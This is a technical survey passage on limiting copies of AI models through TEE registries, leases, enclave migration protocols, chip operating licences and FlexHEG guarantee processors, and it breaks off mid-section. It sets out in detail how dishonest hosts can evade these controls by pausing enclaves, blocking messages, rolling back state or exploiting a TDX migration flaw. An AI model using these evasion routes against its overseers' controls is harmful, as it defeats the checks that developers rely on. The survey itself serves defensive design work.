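The storage service gives correct answers as long as an attacker controls no more than f of its 2f + 1 servers, so three servers can tolerate one bad server and five can tolerate two. Soriente and colleagues let the cloud provider run all the servers and argue that attackers will find them harder to break into than servers that run customers' code. This argument doesn't help when the cloud provider is the licensee and may itself want extra copies. The developer, the licensee and an outside auditor could then run one server each, so that none of them could alter the count alone.

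Distributed counters solve a narrower problem. In ROTE, a group of enclaves on different machines keep one another's counters, which *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) presents as a faster replacement for counters stored in a single machine's hardware. ROTE makes rollback harder, but it keeps state only for applications that consist of one enclave. *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud* gives this as the reason ROTE doesn't suit a registry spread over several hosts. ROTE also depends on a trusted administrator during set-up, because someone who duplicates the group at that point can deceive every program that relies on it. Narrator, a similar system, replaces the administrator with a blockchain. According to *CRISP*, the complexity of services such as ROTE hinders their wide use.

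Using a blockchain as the record doesn't guarantee protection against cloning either. Wilde and colleagues analysed 29 blockchain platforms that use TEEs and found previously undocumented weaknesses to cloning in three that were already in production. One of them, Ten, had a defence against rollback, but an operator could still run extra enclaves to improve its chances of being chosen to propose the next batch of transactions.

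### Detecting a second enclave on the same machine

Briongos and Soriente built CloneBuster for enclaves that have no registry to consult. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all the programs on a machine share. Every enclave running a given program fills the same small part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long reading it back takes. If a second enclave runs that program, it pushes the first one's data out, and the reads become slower. The enclave can then stop and notify its owner.

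CloneBuster's developers tested it on one Xeon server, taking half the measurements with a second enclave present and half without. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed clones and false alarms and is 1 when there are no errors. When each decision drew on 1,024 timings, the score was 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 while a video encoder was running. With a single timing it was about 0.91. CloneBuster adds about 800 lines of code to the enclave, and it slowed a set of cryptographic programs by 4.8% on average.

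These scores are less reassuring for a model that runs for weeks. On the idle machine, 0.2% of the checks with 1,024 timings raised a false alarm. At the speeds Briongos and Soriente report, each check takes about an eighth of a millisecond, so continuous checking would raise around 16 false alarms a second unless the program combined the results of many checks. They intended CloneBuster for short critical stretches of code, such as the steps between incrementing a counter and sealing data.

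CloneBuster can also enforce a limit of more than one copy. Each enclave fills less of the cache, so that the permitted number fit together but one more overflows it. In tests with two to five permitted enclaves, the score fell to 0.917 in the worst case. The number of processor cores also limits how many enclaves can use the method at once.

CloneBuster's main limitation is that it only detects enclaves on the same machine, so it would miss an extra copy that a licensee started on another server. Briongos and Soriente designed it to resist an attacker who has taken over a cloud company's operating system, but not a dishonest cloud company, which could misreport the processor model that the method depends on. They also couldn't establish whether it would catch every way of evading detection by interrupting the enclaves. In a copy-limiting scheme, it may be most useful for protecting the registry's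 start-up. Briongos and Soriente propose a similar use for ROTE and Narrator, where a check during set-up could replace the administrator or the blockchain.

### Working through a lease

A registry can authorise a replacement only after confirming that the old copy has stopped. It can't rely on the operator's report or on a lack of messages from the copy, since an operator who wants an extra copy could lie or block the messages of one that is still running. ReplicaTEE, by Soriente and colleagues, solves this with a lease, a permission to run that expires unless the registry renews it. If the operator asks to shut a copy down, ReplicaTEE still counts it as running until its lease ends.

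Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds, each copy renews it every 20 seconds, and every clock may be wrong by 1%. To keep this safe, *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) requires the registry to treat the lease as active for at least as long as the copy does. The copy therefore starts counting when it sends its request, and the registry starts when it processes the request, which is always later. A slow network can then only shorten the copy's lease.

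Clock errors require an extra margin. If the copy's clock runs 1% slow, 60 / 0.99 = 60.6 seconds pass before it has counted 60. If the registry's clock runs 1% fast, it shows 60.6 × 1.01 = 61.2 seconds at that moment. The registry must therefore wait about 61 seconds after the last renewal before it authorises a replacement. In general, for a lease of length L and a clock error of e:

wait = L × (1 + e) / (1 − e)

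The licensee waits between 41 and 61 seconds, depending on when the copy fails. The registry keeps the place closed for 61 seconds after the last renewal, and up to 20 of those seconds may have passed before the copy crashes.

Renewals put little load on the registry. If 1,250 copies renew every 20 seconds, it handles 62.5 renewals a second. ReplicaTEE peaked at 9,800 a second with three storage servers and 4,700 with five. Starting copies takes more work because the registry has to attest each one, and ReplicaTEE managed 85 or 75 starts a second. At 75 a second, it could admit all 1,250 copies in about 17 seconds, excluding the time to contact Intel's attestation service and to check eight AI chips per copy. Yin and Wang's test of the standard loader suggests that loading the weights could take longer still.

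A 1% clock error is realistic only if nobody tampers with the clocks. A machine's operator can change the time an enclave reads, or slow the clock so that a lease lasts longer. Soriente and colleagues relied on a trusted time function that SGX offered in 2018, but Trach and colleagues describe SGX as lacking a trusted time source. Their solution uses the processor's ordinary clock, which the enclave checks after each interruption against an instruction whose speed the operator can't change.

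The check is rough, so they allow for a clock error of up to 50%. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events in a small model of the system. It found no violation when the registry waited three times as long as the copy. The formula gives the same multiple (1.5 / 0.5 = 3). With a 60-second lease, a replacement would have to wait 180 seconds, or 120 if the registry has an accurate clock of its own.

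Shortening the lease to 20 seconds brings the wait back to 60 seconds, even with a 50% clock error. If each copy renews three times per lease, the load rises to 187.5 renewals a second. But T-LEASE also requires a copy to renew after any interruption, because the enclave can't measure how long it was suspended. If this happened eight times a second to each of the 1,250 copies, they would send 10,000 renewals a second, slightly more than ReplicaTEE's peak. Trach and colleagues had to reconfigure their test machines to interrupt enclaves less often. A registry for hostile operators may therefore need capacity for far more than 62.5 renewals a second.

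### When the network fails

A copy that loses contact with the registry can keep running for 40 to 60 seconds, depending on how recently it renewed. After that, the designer has to choose between maintaining service and keeping the number of copies within the cap.

If the copy stops, the cap holds. But a registry failure of more than a minute would shut down all 1,250 copies, and users would lose the service even though the registry plays no part in running the model.

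If the copy continues running, the service stays up, but the registry will authorise a replacement after 61 seconds, and the operator will then have two copies. An operator could cause this deliberately by disconnecting one server.

The registry could also let the copy continue and authorise no replacement until that copy confirms it has shut down. This keeps the service running and maintains the cap. However, a copy that crashes can't send the confirmation, so the licensee can run one fewer copy until someone investigates. The developer also can no longer end a licence by refusing to renew it.

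Longer leases make failures less disruptive without removing the choice. A 10-minute lease, renewed every 200 seconds, lets every copy survive an outage of at least 400 seconds and reduces the load to 6.25 renewals a second. With a 1% clock error, a replacement then waits just over 10 minutes. Soriente and colleagues describe lease length as a trade-off between security and the overhead of renewals. For large AI models that overhead is small, at least if nobody tampers with the clocks, so the developer would mostly weigh disruption from outages against how long an unwanted copy can keep running.

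The right choice also depends on the purpose of the cap. For a licensee with 100 authorised copies, one extra copy for a few minutes adds 1% to its capacity, and a developer might accept that to avoid an outage. Gomes proposes a similar compromise, in which a chip that misses a report loses some capability but is not shut down at once. A brief overlap matters more when the cap is one, because two copies of an agent, each acting as if it were in charge of the same task, could send the same payment twice.

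### When the host pauses a copy

Leases can also fail when the clocks are accurate and the network works, because an enclave can't prevent the host from pausing it immediately after it checks its lease. Suppose a copy checks its lease at 59 seconds, finds it valid and prepares to send a result. The host pauses it then and resumes it at 70 seconds. By that time the registry has authorised a replacement, but the old copy continues and sends its result as if the lease were still valid.

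Checking the lease more often doesn't close the gap, because the pause can always fall between the check and the action. Trach and colleagues close it with a feature of some Intel processors that groups several steps into one transaction. The enclave checks the lease and hands over the result in the same transaction, and if anything interrupts it, the processor undoes both steps. The copy then has to renew its lease before it can try again. The host can still delay the result after the enclave hands it over, so the recipient may need to reject late results.

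In most tests, this and the clock checks reduced performance by no more than 5%, but the tests were on ordinary server programs running on general-purpose processors. An AI model does most of its computation on separate chips, outside any transaction on the host processor. A loader could check the lease before each step of text generation, so that a resumed copy would produce at most the output of the step already under way. One extra step would not matter for a cap on computing capacity, but an agent can start a payment or delete a file with the output of a single step.

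## Moving or restarting a copy without creating a second

A lease deals with copies that fail or lose contact, because the registry only has to wait for the lease to expire. Operators also move copies that are working normally, for example to service a machine or spread the load. The copy on the new machine (the target) then has to take over from the one on the old machine (the source). Two copies run if the source stops too late, but if it stops too early and the target fails to start, the service and its work in progress are lost.

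Many AI services can avoid a live move. A copy that answers chat requests can finish those in progress and shut down, and a new copy can start elsewhere once the lease has expired. With the 1% clock error in the earlier example, this takes about a minute, during which one of 1,250 copies, or 0.08% of capacity, is idle. Live moves matter more when only one copy is allowed, or when an agent is halfway through a long task and would otherwise lose its progress.

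### Who stops first

A dishonest host can exploit a badly timed move even if the second copy runs only briefly. *Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud*, by Gu, Hua and colleagues, gives the example of a mail server in an enclave. A client drafts an email to a list of friends, deletes one of them, Eve, from the list, and then sends the email. The host copies the server's state to a second machine after the client writes the draft, then lets the first machine handle the deletion and the second handle the sending. The second machine's list still includes Eve, so she gets the email even though the client received a proper acknowledgement of the deletion.

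To prevent this, the source has to stop permanently before the target handles anything. But the source can't be sure that the target has everything it needs. The network may lose any message, including the one that confirms receipt, and a further confirmation could be lost too. The designer therefore has to choose which failure to accept if the last message is lost.

Gu and colleagues' method for moving an enclave prevents a second copy from running but can lose the only one. A control thread inside the source enclave halts the other threads and encrypts the enclave's memory with a fresh migration key. The host carries the encrypted file to the target. The control thread then attests a new enclave there, running the same program, and sends it the key last. The thread can cancel the move before this step by deleting the key, which makes the file useless, but it never lets the source resume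 after sending the key. It opens a secure channel to only one target, so nobody can restore the file twice. If the target crashes just after receiving the key, no copy is left.

This self-destroying design was tested on laptops, with small programs for image compression and encryption. Moving a virtual machine with 64 such enclaves took about 5% longer than moving one without enclaves, and the downtime was 3 milliseconds longer.

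In *Reliable migration of WebAssembly enclaves*, Geisler and Gunn propose a fair exchange protocol to prevent both loss and duplication. Either both sides get what they are due or neither does, and the source resumes if the exchange fails. Such protocols generally need a third party to settle the outcome when one side stops responding, and the registry could do this in a copy-limiting scheme. Geisler and Gunn presented the idea on a poster, without measurements.

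### TALOS in four phases

TALOS, one of the two prototypes behind Gomes's copy limit, keeps the source in reserve until there is evidence that the target is working. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*, the preprint that describes TALOS, divides a move into four phases. Each machine runs a Migration Service inside its TEE. This service starts the protected programs as its own child processes, so it can inspect them.

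1. **Enrolment.** Each Migration Service creates a key pair. A trusted party called the Orchestrator checks the service and signs a certificate for the public key. For each program, the Orchestrator also supplies a graph of the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the program should make while it reloads its state. The service then sets up a map from each program's measurement to a flag showing whether that program is active. This phase happens once per machine, and the Orchestrator takes no part in later moves.
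2. **State export.** The target asks the source for a program. The source checks the target's certificate and looks in its own map to confirm that the program is active. It suspends the program and has it export its working state, such as memory contents, open files and keys. The two services agree on a shared secret, which the source uses to encrypt the state. It sends the result with a fresh nonce, and computes a reference hash of the program's memory layout and expected system calls.
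3. **Import with proof of execution.** The target decrypts the state, checks that nobody has altered it and launches the program. While the program reloads its state, the Migration Service records its memory layout and system calls. It combines a hash of these with the nonce and the shared secret, sends the result to the source, and marks the program as active in its own map.
4. **Verification.** The source computes the same value from its reference hash. If the two match, it ends its own copy and marks the program as migrated. If they don't, it aborts the move.

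Strict proof of execution ties a function's output to a hash of the code and a nonce, and is valid only if nothing interrupted the function. TALOS allows interruptions because a long-running program can't avoid them. Its proof shows that the expected program loaded and made the expected system calls while restoring its state. Recording stops at a predefined call that marks the state as reloaded, so the proof doesn't cover later behaviour. For an AI model, it would cover even less, because the system calls come from the host processor and most of the computation happens on the AI chips.

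TALOS also lets a program keep its hardware counter's value when it moves, which the usual defences against rollback don't allow. The program exports the value with the rest of its state, and the target adds it to a new counter starting at zero.

The order of the phases could allow two copies to run. The target starts the program in phase 3, before the source ends its own copy in phase 4. The source's copy stays suspended in between, so normally only one runs. But the host controls the network and could block the proof from reaching the source. If the source then stops waiting and resumes its copy, two copies run. If it waits forever, the limit holds, but the service stays down if the target really has failed. The protocol as published sets no timeout for this case, and the source never sends the target a final permission to run.

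### Checking the TALOS figures

The developers tested TALOS on a server with an Intel Xeon D-1736NT processor, running each type of application 1,000 times. The applications ranged from self-contained programs to ones that share memory and exchange data with other processes. The SGX version needed 30 more lines of code in Gramine, software that runs ordinary programs inside SGX enclaves, not counting the Migration Service, which a model's developer would also have to trust.

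The developers put a complete move at about 550 milliseconds, but their own breakdown gives a higher total:

| Phase | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| State export | 259.28 |
| Import with proof of execution | 461.56 |
| Verification | 86.12 |
| Sum | 806.96 |

They don't explain the difference. The breakdown also gives the target's check of the source an average of 59.35 milliseconds but a maximum of 44.56, which is impossible. The steps of the import phase add up to the phase total only if the average is 59.35, so the maximum is probably wrong.

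A quarter of a second makes little difference to an AI service, but the errors are a reason for some caution about the other timings. TALOS took roughly twice as long as rsync, a standard file-copying tool, in a comparison that excluded network delays.

On a small board with a RISC-V processor (an open design), the developers tested only the proof of execution. Tracing system calls slowed the most complex application by 1.57%. Reading the program's memory layout took another 868 milliseconds, longer than the entire move on the Intel server. They did not test a GPU or a large model, and TALOS isn't meant to withstand side-channel attacks.

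### What stops a fresh launch elsewhere

TALOS's claim to allow only one copy depends on the target machine's map of active programs. If someone tries to move the same program to the target several times at once, the target refuses once the program's measurement is active. A third machine has its own map, in which the program isn't active, so the protocol doesn't stop an operator from launching the program there from scratch.

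The Orchestrator could set a policy at enrolment that assigns each program to one machine, but it takes no part in later moves, so the policy would be out of date after the first one. Tracking which machine should have the program would require a shared record, which TALOS is designed to work without.

A fresh launch has none of the original's working state, so for many programs it would be of little use to an attacker. But most of an AI model's value is in its weights, so an enclave that starts from scratch and can obtain the key to decrypt them is a full extra copy. TALOS, like PALÆMON's counter, therefore limits copies only within each machine.

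The map also identifies programs only by their measurement, and the generic loader described earlier has the same measurement whichever model it loads. TALOS would therefore stop an operator from running two different models on one machine, but not from running the same model on two machines. TALOS can add a checked handover to Gomes's proposal, but a registry that controls the key would have to enforce the limit on copies.

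### Keyfort's atomic handover

An atomic handover either completes, leaving only the target active, or fails, leaving only the source active. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, a system built to achieve this. It was intended for cars and small connected devices, whose owners might need to move a paid subscription to a replacement part.

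Keyfort works in the Security Monitor, the trusted firmware that creates and destroys enclaves on RISC-V chips. The operating system can't override it. A move goes as follows:

1. The owner tells the target's monitor to expect the program. The monitor creates the enclave but keeps it disabled.
2. The owner sends the details of the move to both monitors, and each starts a timeout.
3. The source enclave encrypts its state and stops accepting input. The key depends on the session between the monitors and on the measurements of both enclaves, so it fits only this move.
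4. The source's monitor pauses the source, and the target's monitor then enables the target. The target decrypts the state but doesn't accept input yet.
5. The target reports that it is ready. Its monitor tells the source's monitor to destroy the source and waits for confirmation.
6. When the confirmation arrives, the target starts accepting input, and its monitor reports success to the source's monitor.

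If something fails before step 5, the timeouts expire, the source resumes and the target's monitor destroys the target. The danger is that the confirmation gets lost after the source has gone, so the target's timeout expires and neither copy runs. The source's monitor can resend the confirmation a few times, then raises an alarm for the owner to investigate.

Wilde and colleagues considered keeping the source until the report of success arrives. The system could then recover by itself, but both copies might be active for a while if messages went missing. They preferred the alarm. The designs so far compare as follows:

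| Design | When the source gives up running for good | If the crucial message gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destroy | When it sends the migration key | No copy runs |
| Fair exchange | When the exchange succeeds | The source resumes |
| TALOS | After it has checked the proof of execution | Not specified; two copies if the source resumes |
| Keyfort | Before the target accepts input | No copy runs, and the owner gets an alarm |

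Keyfort's guarantee also has to hold if the monitor crashes. When the monitor restarts, it reloads its record of the move from storage. If an attacker can replace that record with an older one, both copies may run, or neither. Keyfort therefore needs storage that resists rollback, which many vehicles already have in their flash memory.

The monitor also refuses to start an enclave if the device already runs N enclaves with the same measurement, where N is 1 unless the developer sets it higher. The attestation report includes N, so a verifier can see which limit applies. But each monitor counts only the enclaves on its own device, so, as with TALOS, an operator can still launch a fresh copy of the program on another device.

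Keyfort adds about 750 lines of code to the monitor, 540 of them for moves and updates. Wilde and colleagues tested it on two small boards joined by a 311-megabit connection. The service was down for less than 0.7 seconds with up to 16 kilobytes of state, and for 3.7 seconds with 1 megabyte. They left out the time to set up encrypted connections, which they put at 100–200 milliseconds. For services that can't tolerate delays, they recommend keeping the state below 4 kilobytes.

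Most of the 3.7 seconds comes from encryption on a slow processor. Updating a program in place, without using the network, caused 2.9 seconds of downtime for the same megabyte. At that rate 1 terabyte would take nearly five weeks, so these timings can't be scaled up to AI servers. The same order of steps could work on an AI server, provided it has firmware or a hardware module that can do what the monitor does.

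### A clock that leases can use

Keyfort's third module provides trusted time, which leases need and SGX lacks. RISC-V chips have a timer register that only the most privileged firmware can change, and Keyfort reserves it for the monitor. Reading the time since the device last restarted takes an enclave 0.36 microseconds, and getting its own running time from the monitor takes 7.22 microseconds.

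Wilde and colleagues suggest using the enclave's own running time to check leases and bill subscriptions. This suits billing but would be a mistake for limiting copies, because the count stops whenever the host pauses the enclave. A copy paused for an hour would resume with a lease that still appeared valid, even if the registry had since given its place to another copy. A copy-limiting lease should instead use the time since restart, which keeps advancing during a pause.

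They also report that Intel's TDX includes a trusted timer, a feature SGX dropped in 2020. If that timer remains reliable on a hostile host, a registry for TDX machines might need only the 61-second wait calculated earlier, rather than the 180 seconds that T-LEASE's rougher clock check would require.

### Restarting from a saved state

When a lease expires after a crash, the replacement must start from an earlier state. An operator could choose an old one or use the same one twice.

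Gu and colleagues require the owner's approval to restore an enclave from a snapshot, but not for a planned move, because the source enclave supervises the move. When an enclave saves a snapshot, it gets the encryption key from its owner, and whoever wants to restore the snapshot has to ask the owner for the key again. The owner therefore has a log of every restoration and can ask the cloud company why suspicious ones were necessary. In a copy-limiting scheme, the registry could hold these keys and release one only when fewer copies are running than the cap allows.

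Even an authorised restoration can lead an agent to repeat an action. If it restarts from an hour-old snapshot, it has no record of a payment it made half an hour ago and may make the payment again, although only one copy is running. A cap on copies can't prevent this, so the agent would need to check an outside record of completed actions before acting.

Keyfort handles a software update as a move within one device. The old version transfers its state to the new one, with less than 10 milliseconds of downtime for up to 16 kilobytes. The monitor records the latest version and will not start any other unless an authorised update is under way. On a server, a rule like this would block the retired-loader attack described earlier, but only on machines that had already recorded the newer version.

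### Larger programs and whole virtual machines

TALOS and Keyfort moved small programs, while *ConstMig*, by Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, worked with enclaves of several gigabytes. The usual method for SGX pauses the program, copies all its memory to the target machine and resumes it there. Kumar and colleagues found that this took about 8 seconds for 1 gigabyte and 160 seconds for 20, which is about how long their 1-gigabit-per-second connection needs just to carry the data.

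ConstMig shortens the interruption by starting the target before most of the memory has arrived. The source first sends the migration key and a small part of the state. The target then begins work and fetches the remaining pages in the background, or sooner if the program needs them. ConstMig reduced downtime by 77–96% compared with MigSGX, the best earlier system, in tests with databases, graph searches and a simple machine-learning program. The source's memory stays in use until the transfer ends, when the source wipes it. If the target crashes after taking over, the copy is lost.

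Intel TDX already supports moving whole virtual machines while they run. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), the host only carries encrypted data, while Intel's TDX module and small protected virtual machines called Migration TDs control the move. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) adds that the Migration TDs examine attestation evidence and exchange session keys. As in ConstMig, the target can start before all the memory has arrived.

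SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers found a flaw in the move process that let a host open a protected machine to debugging while the target was importing it. The host could then read the machine's entire decrypted state and build another machine from it. A move can happen at any time, so a host could carry out the attack after the key service had approved the machine and released the key to the weights. Intel (2026) rated the flaw as high severity in February and issued firmware updates. A developer that doesn't need live moves could configure its key service to refuse any machine that permits them.

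TDX moves a virtual machine's metadata, processor state and private memory. A model server keeps its weights and current conversations mostly in GPU memory, so these would have to be moved and protected separately.

### Moving a trillion-parameter model

None of these designs has been used to move a model running on AI chips, so the transfer time for the trillion-parameter example can only be estimated. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A 400-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in 20 seconds, assuming it runs at full speed and encryption doesn't slow it down.

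The weights don't change while the model runs, so the operator can put the encrypted file on the target's disks days ahead. Then only the session state has to move, though this could still be large. The eight chips in the example have 536 gigabytes left over for conversations in progress, and if that memory is full, the transfer takes about 11 seconds.

The operator could instead send the text of the conversations and let the target recompute the rest. If each of the group's 200 users has a history of 100,000 tokens, at about 4 bytes per token, the text comes to 80 megabytes and crosses the connection in under 2 milliseconds. The target would then have to reprocess all 20 million tokens, which could easily take longer than 11 seconds. A single agent with one 100,000-token history has only 400 kilobytes of text and needs little recomputation.

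Getting the weights from disk into the chips may take longer than either transfer. Yin and Wang needed between 8.4 and 287 seconds for a much smaller model, depending on the loader. The developer can deal with this delay in two ways:

- **Hold back the key until the source has stopped.** The target has only an encrypted file until then, so encryption itself enforces the cap. The service is down for as long as the weights take to load.
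- **Release the key early and let the target load the weights but refuse requests.** This resembles Keyfort's disabled enclave, and the interruption is short. But two groups of chips now hold readable weights, and only the loader's code keeps the second from working. An operator who finds a flaw in the loader gets a complete extra copy.

Early loading also undermines a safety argument in ConstMig. If the target gets the migration key but its acknowledgement never reaches the source, the source resumes. Kumar and colleagues consider this safe because the target has received no data from the source and is only a fresh enclave. But if the weights are already in its chips, a fresh enclave could serve users just as well as the original.

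### Handing over through the registry

A registry could avoid much of the uncertainty about the last message, because both machines can check with it which one may run. The source would stop, encrypt its session state, and send the registry the key and a signed statement that it has stopped. The registry would transfer the source's place to the target in a single entry and give the target the key. If a message were lost, either machine could repeat its request and receive the same answer.

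The registry could reassign the place as soon as it received the signed statement, because the statement comes from an attested enclave whose code doesn't let it resume. If no statement arrived, the registry would wait for the lease to expire, as ReplicaTEE does. If the target crashed, the registry could wait for the target's lease to expire and then offer the place and the same encrypted state to a third machine, though an agent restarted from that state might repeat whatever the target had done before crashing. None of the prototypes tested this combination.

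This would make the registry more sensitive, because anyone who obtained both its keys and the encrypted files could read users' conversations. That is a reason to run the registry in an enclave. No copy could move while the registry was down, although running copies would continue until their leases expired.

The licence has to leave room for moves as well. If a licensee's 100 copies fill all 800 of its permitted chips, it can't load a copy onto new chips before stopping the old one. Permission for eight spare chips would let it move one copy at a time. If each move takes five minutes, mostly to load the weights, moving all 100 copies would take a little over eight hours. With 80 spare chips it would take 50 minutes, but meanwhile the licensee would have ten more copies loaded than it may run.

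## Chips that refuse unlicensed models

Withholding a decryption key does not stop people from running weights that a developer has published or a thief has copied in readable form. Gomes notes that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free tools run compressed versions on home computers. Any restriction on extra copies of such a model has to be built into the chip. A chip could refuse to run without a licence, refuse models that are not on a list, or refuse to exchange data with more than a set number of other chips.

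### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed message that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues call the scheme offline licensing, because the chip can check the message without a network connection:

1. An authority writes a licence with the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of work, and signs it with a private key.
2. The operator loads the licence onto the chip. Any channel will do, as Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out, which suits data centres that keep their machines off the internet.
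3. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which it stores in memory that nobody can rewrite. It also checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted. These checks rule out forged licences, licences meant for another chip and licences used twice.
4. A protected meter on the chip counts the work done.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. It could slow everything, or only one function such as memory transfers.

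Chips that refuse unlicensed models have commercial precedents. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, stops a machine from starting if the signature on its firmware is wrong. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors. But someone with a stolen frontier model would have much more to gain from breaking the licence check than an Intel customer, who would get only a few extra features.

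The licences must expire. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that expiry is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. An owner who blocks new licences can't keep the chip running, because it stops when its current licence expires.

The lease described earlier works on the same principle, but it covers one copy of one model and lasts about a minute, whereas an operating licence covers a chip, whatever it is running, and might last three months. Someone who stole licensed chips could therefore use them for up to three months.

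The meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations, or data moved to memory or between chips. O'Gara and colleagues report an earlier argument by James Petrie for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track, hard to falsify and a good guide to how much computing a chip has done. A chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second uses about 15.6 quadrillion in 90 days, so a licence for that many cycles would last 180 days if the operator ran the chip only half the time. Petrie and Aarne warn of such hoarding and suggest usage reports to discourage it. Without these reports, chips might still be running months after an authority stopped issuing licences. A secure clock avoids the problem if it keeps time while the chip is off.

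Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips, although the manufacturer would probably have to help, because the chips accept only firmware that it has signed.

This kind of licence limits computation but not which models the chips run. An operator with 800 licensed chips can run copies of any model on them, and could use chips licensed for weather forecasting to run a stolen model.

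### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

A chip needs a way to inspect the computations it runs if it is to treat one model differently from another. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for giving chips this ability. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the two reports by Petrie and his co-authors.

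The design puts a small guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything else, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can read the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a set of rules, and block work that breaks the rules. It can also encrypt a model so that only approved chips can receive it. The rules are software, so the authorities behind the scheme can change them after the chips are sold.

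A change to the rules takes effect only if enough of the parties named in advance sign it, for example three out of five governments. Operators might decline to install it, so each licence also sets a minimum version of the rules, and a chip with an older version stops. With three-month licences, an operator can put off a new rule for up to three months. If the rule names a newly stolen model, the thief may have that long to use it. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only, so nothing can leak out of an isolated data centre.

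Petrie and colleagues also consider a baseline ruleset, the permissions a chip keeps when its licence expires. This protects owners from an authority that refuses licences unfairly. One version would let small groups of chips run anything, on the assumption that they can't do much harm. Whether that assumption holds for covert deployment depends on the size of the group. If the baseline allowed groups of eight, each group could run a full copy of the trillion-parameter model without a licence.

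The guarantee processor could sit in several places. It would be best able to observe the chip's activity, and hardest to bypass, if it were on the AI chip itself, but only the chip's manufacturer could put it there. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option for outside developers is the network interface controller, which connects AI chips to the data centre's wider network. It already handles the traffic between servers, and some data-centre companies install their own controllers.

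That position suits monitoring training runs, in which servers constantly exchange results, better than finding copies. A copy that fits on one eight-chip server communicates internally over NVLink, so little except requests and answers may pass through the network controller. The controller could also read the AI chips' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne caution that a skilled operator might falsify what it reads, and that NVIDIA's protected mode, at the time they wrote, blocked other companies' devices from such access. The FlexHEG design that outsiders could build soonest may therefore be one of the weaker ones for recognising a model.

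### How soon it could arrive

Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies were planning to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030. That goal looks optimistic, since they estimated in April 2025 that deployment would come between 2027 and 2029 if the parts fit existing hardware easily.

Building FlexHEG into the AI chips would take longer. Changing all the leading designs would take an estimated one to four years, and the older generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, this period would end between mid-2030 and autumn 2034. Even then, chips too old to train the newest models could still run existing ones, so a scheme against covert deployment would have to wait longer for the old chips to disappear.

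Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They thought developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10–100 million, and their estimates for its parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years.

All these figures are forecasts of how long the work would take once someone took it on. The only FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 took detailed measurements of power use. These measurements can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but that is still far from refusing to run a particular model.

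### Recognising a model on a chip

The simplest rule would have every chip refuse to run weights whose hash is on a forbidden list. An operator could evade the list by changing a single number in the weights, which wouldn't noticeably affect the model's answers. Even unaltered weights might not match the list, because each chip in a group of eight holds only part of the model and the operator's software determines how to divide it.

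A more tolerant check would look for similarity. Petrie and Aarne discuss programs that infer what a chip is doing from its memory use, communications and power consumption. An operator who doesn't mind getting caught a few times could keep adjusting the workload until it passed. Honest operators could also set off false alarms and have to choose between revealing confidential work and losing the use of their chips. The method is meant to identify types of work, such as training. Distinguishing between large language models of similar design would be harder. Neither FlexHEG report tests a list of forbidden models against altered weights.

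With a list of permitted models, the chip runs only what an authority has signed, so it rejects a stolen model and every altered version of it without having to identify them. Petrie and colleagues suggest a list like this as part of the baseline, with signatures for popular models and other common workloads. The signature would have to cover the program as well as the weights, because the chip processes weights as ordinary numbers, and a permitted general-purpose program could otherwise load a forbidden model as data.

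Requiring signatures restricts everyone. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model on its own records would need a new signature. Many of the two million models on Hugging Face are adaptations of this kind. Approvals can also be mistaken. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release, when an irrevocable signature would still let it run.

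Training is impossible under such a list, since every step produces weights that nobody has signed. Petrie and colleagues expect developers to apply for operating licences for general computing, while the baseline would be enough for most chips serving users. But a chip licensed for general computing can also run a stolen model. If 2,000 of an operator's 10,000 chips had such licences, they could hold 250 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

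Another FlexHEG rule could check where data came from, so the chip would not need to recognise the model. Petrie and Aarne propose it to stop developers from hiding part of a training run by bringing its results in as outside data. Small amounts could enter freely, but larger amounts would need a hash signed by an auditor who had inspected the data, or proof that the hash had existed for some months. The same rule could stop recently stolen weights, because a terabyte of data would be too large to enter without a signature or proof of age, however the thief had altered it. It would not stop a model published a year ago, since the file's hash would be old enough to pass. Requiring an auditor's signature in every case would close that gap, but every large dataset would then need approval.

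### AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that blocks unapproved language models, though on much smaller hardware. It is meant to protect companies that sell devices with a language model already installed, because a reseller might replace the model with another that could behave badly and damage the manufacturer's reputation.

The system puts a watermark, a hidden signature specific to the device, into the model before sale. In each layer, the manufacturer slightly changes the weights so that certain secret inputs produce outputs that decode to a chosen string of bits. The signature averages 20 bits per layer, or 640 bits for a 32-layer model.

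The model then runs outside the device's trusted execution environment, which is too small to hold it, and a program inside checks it regularly:

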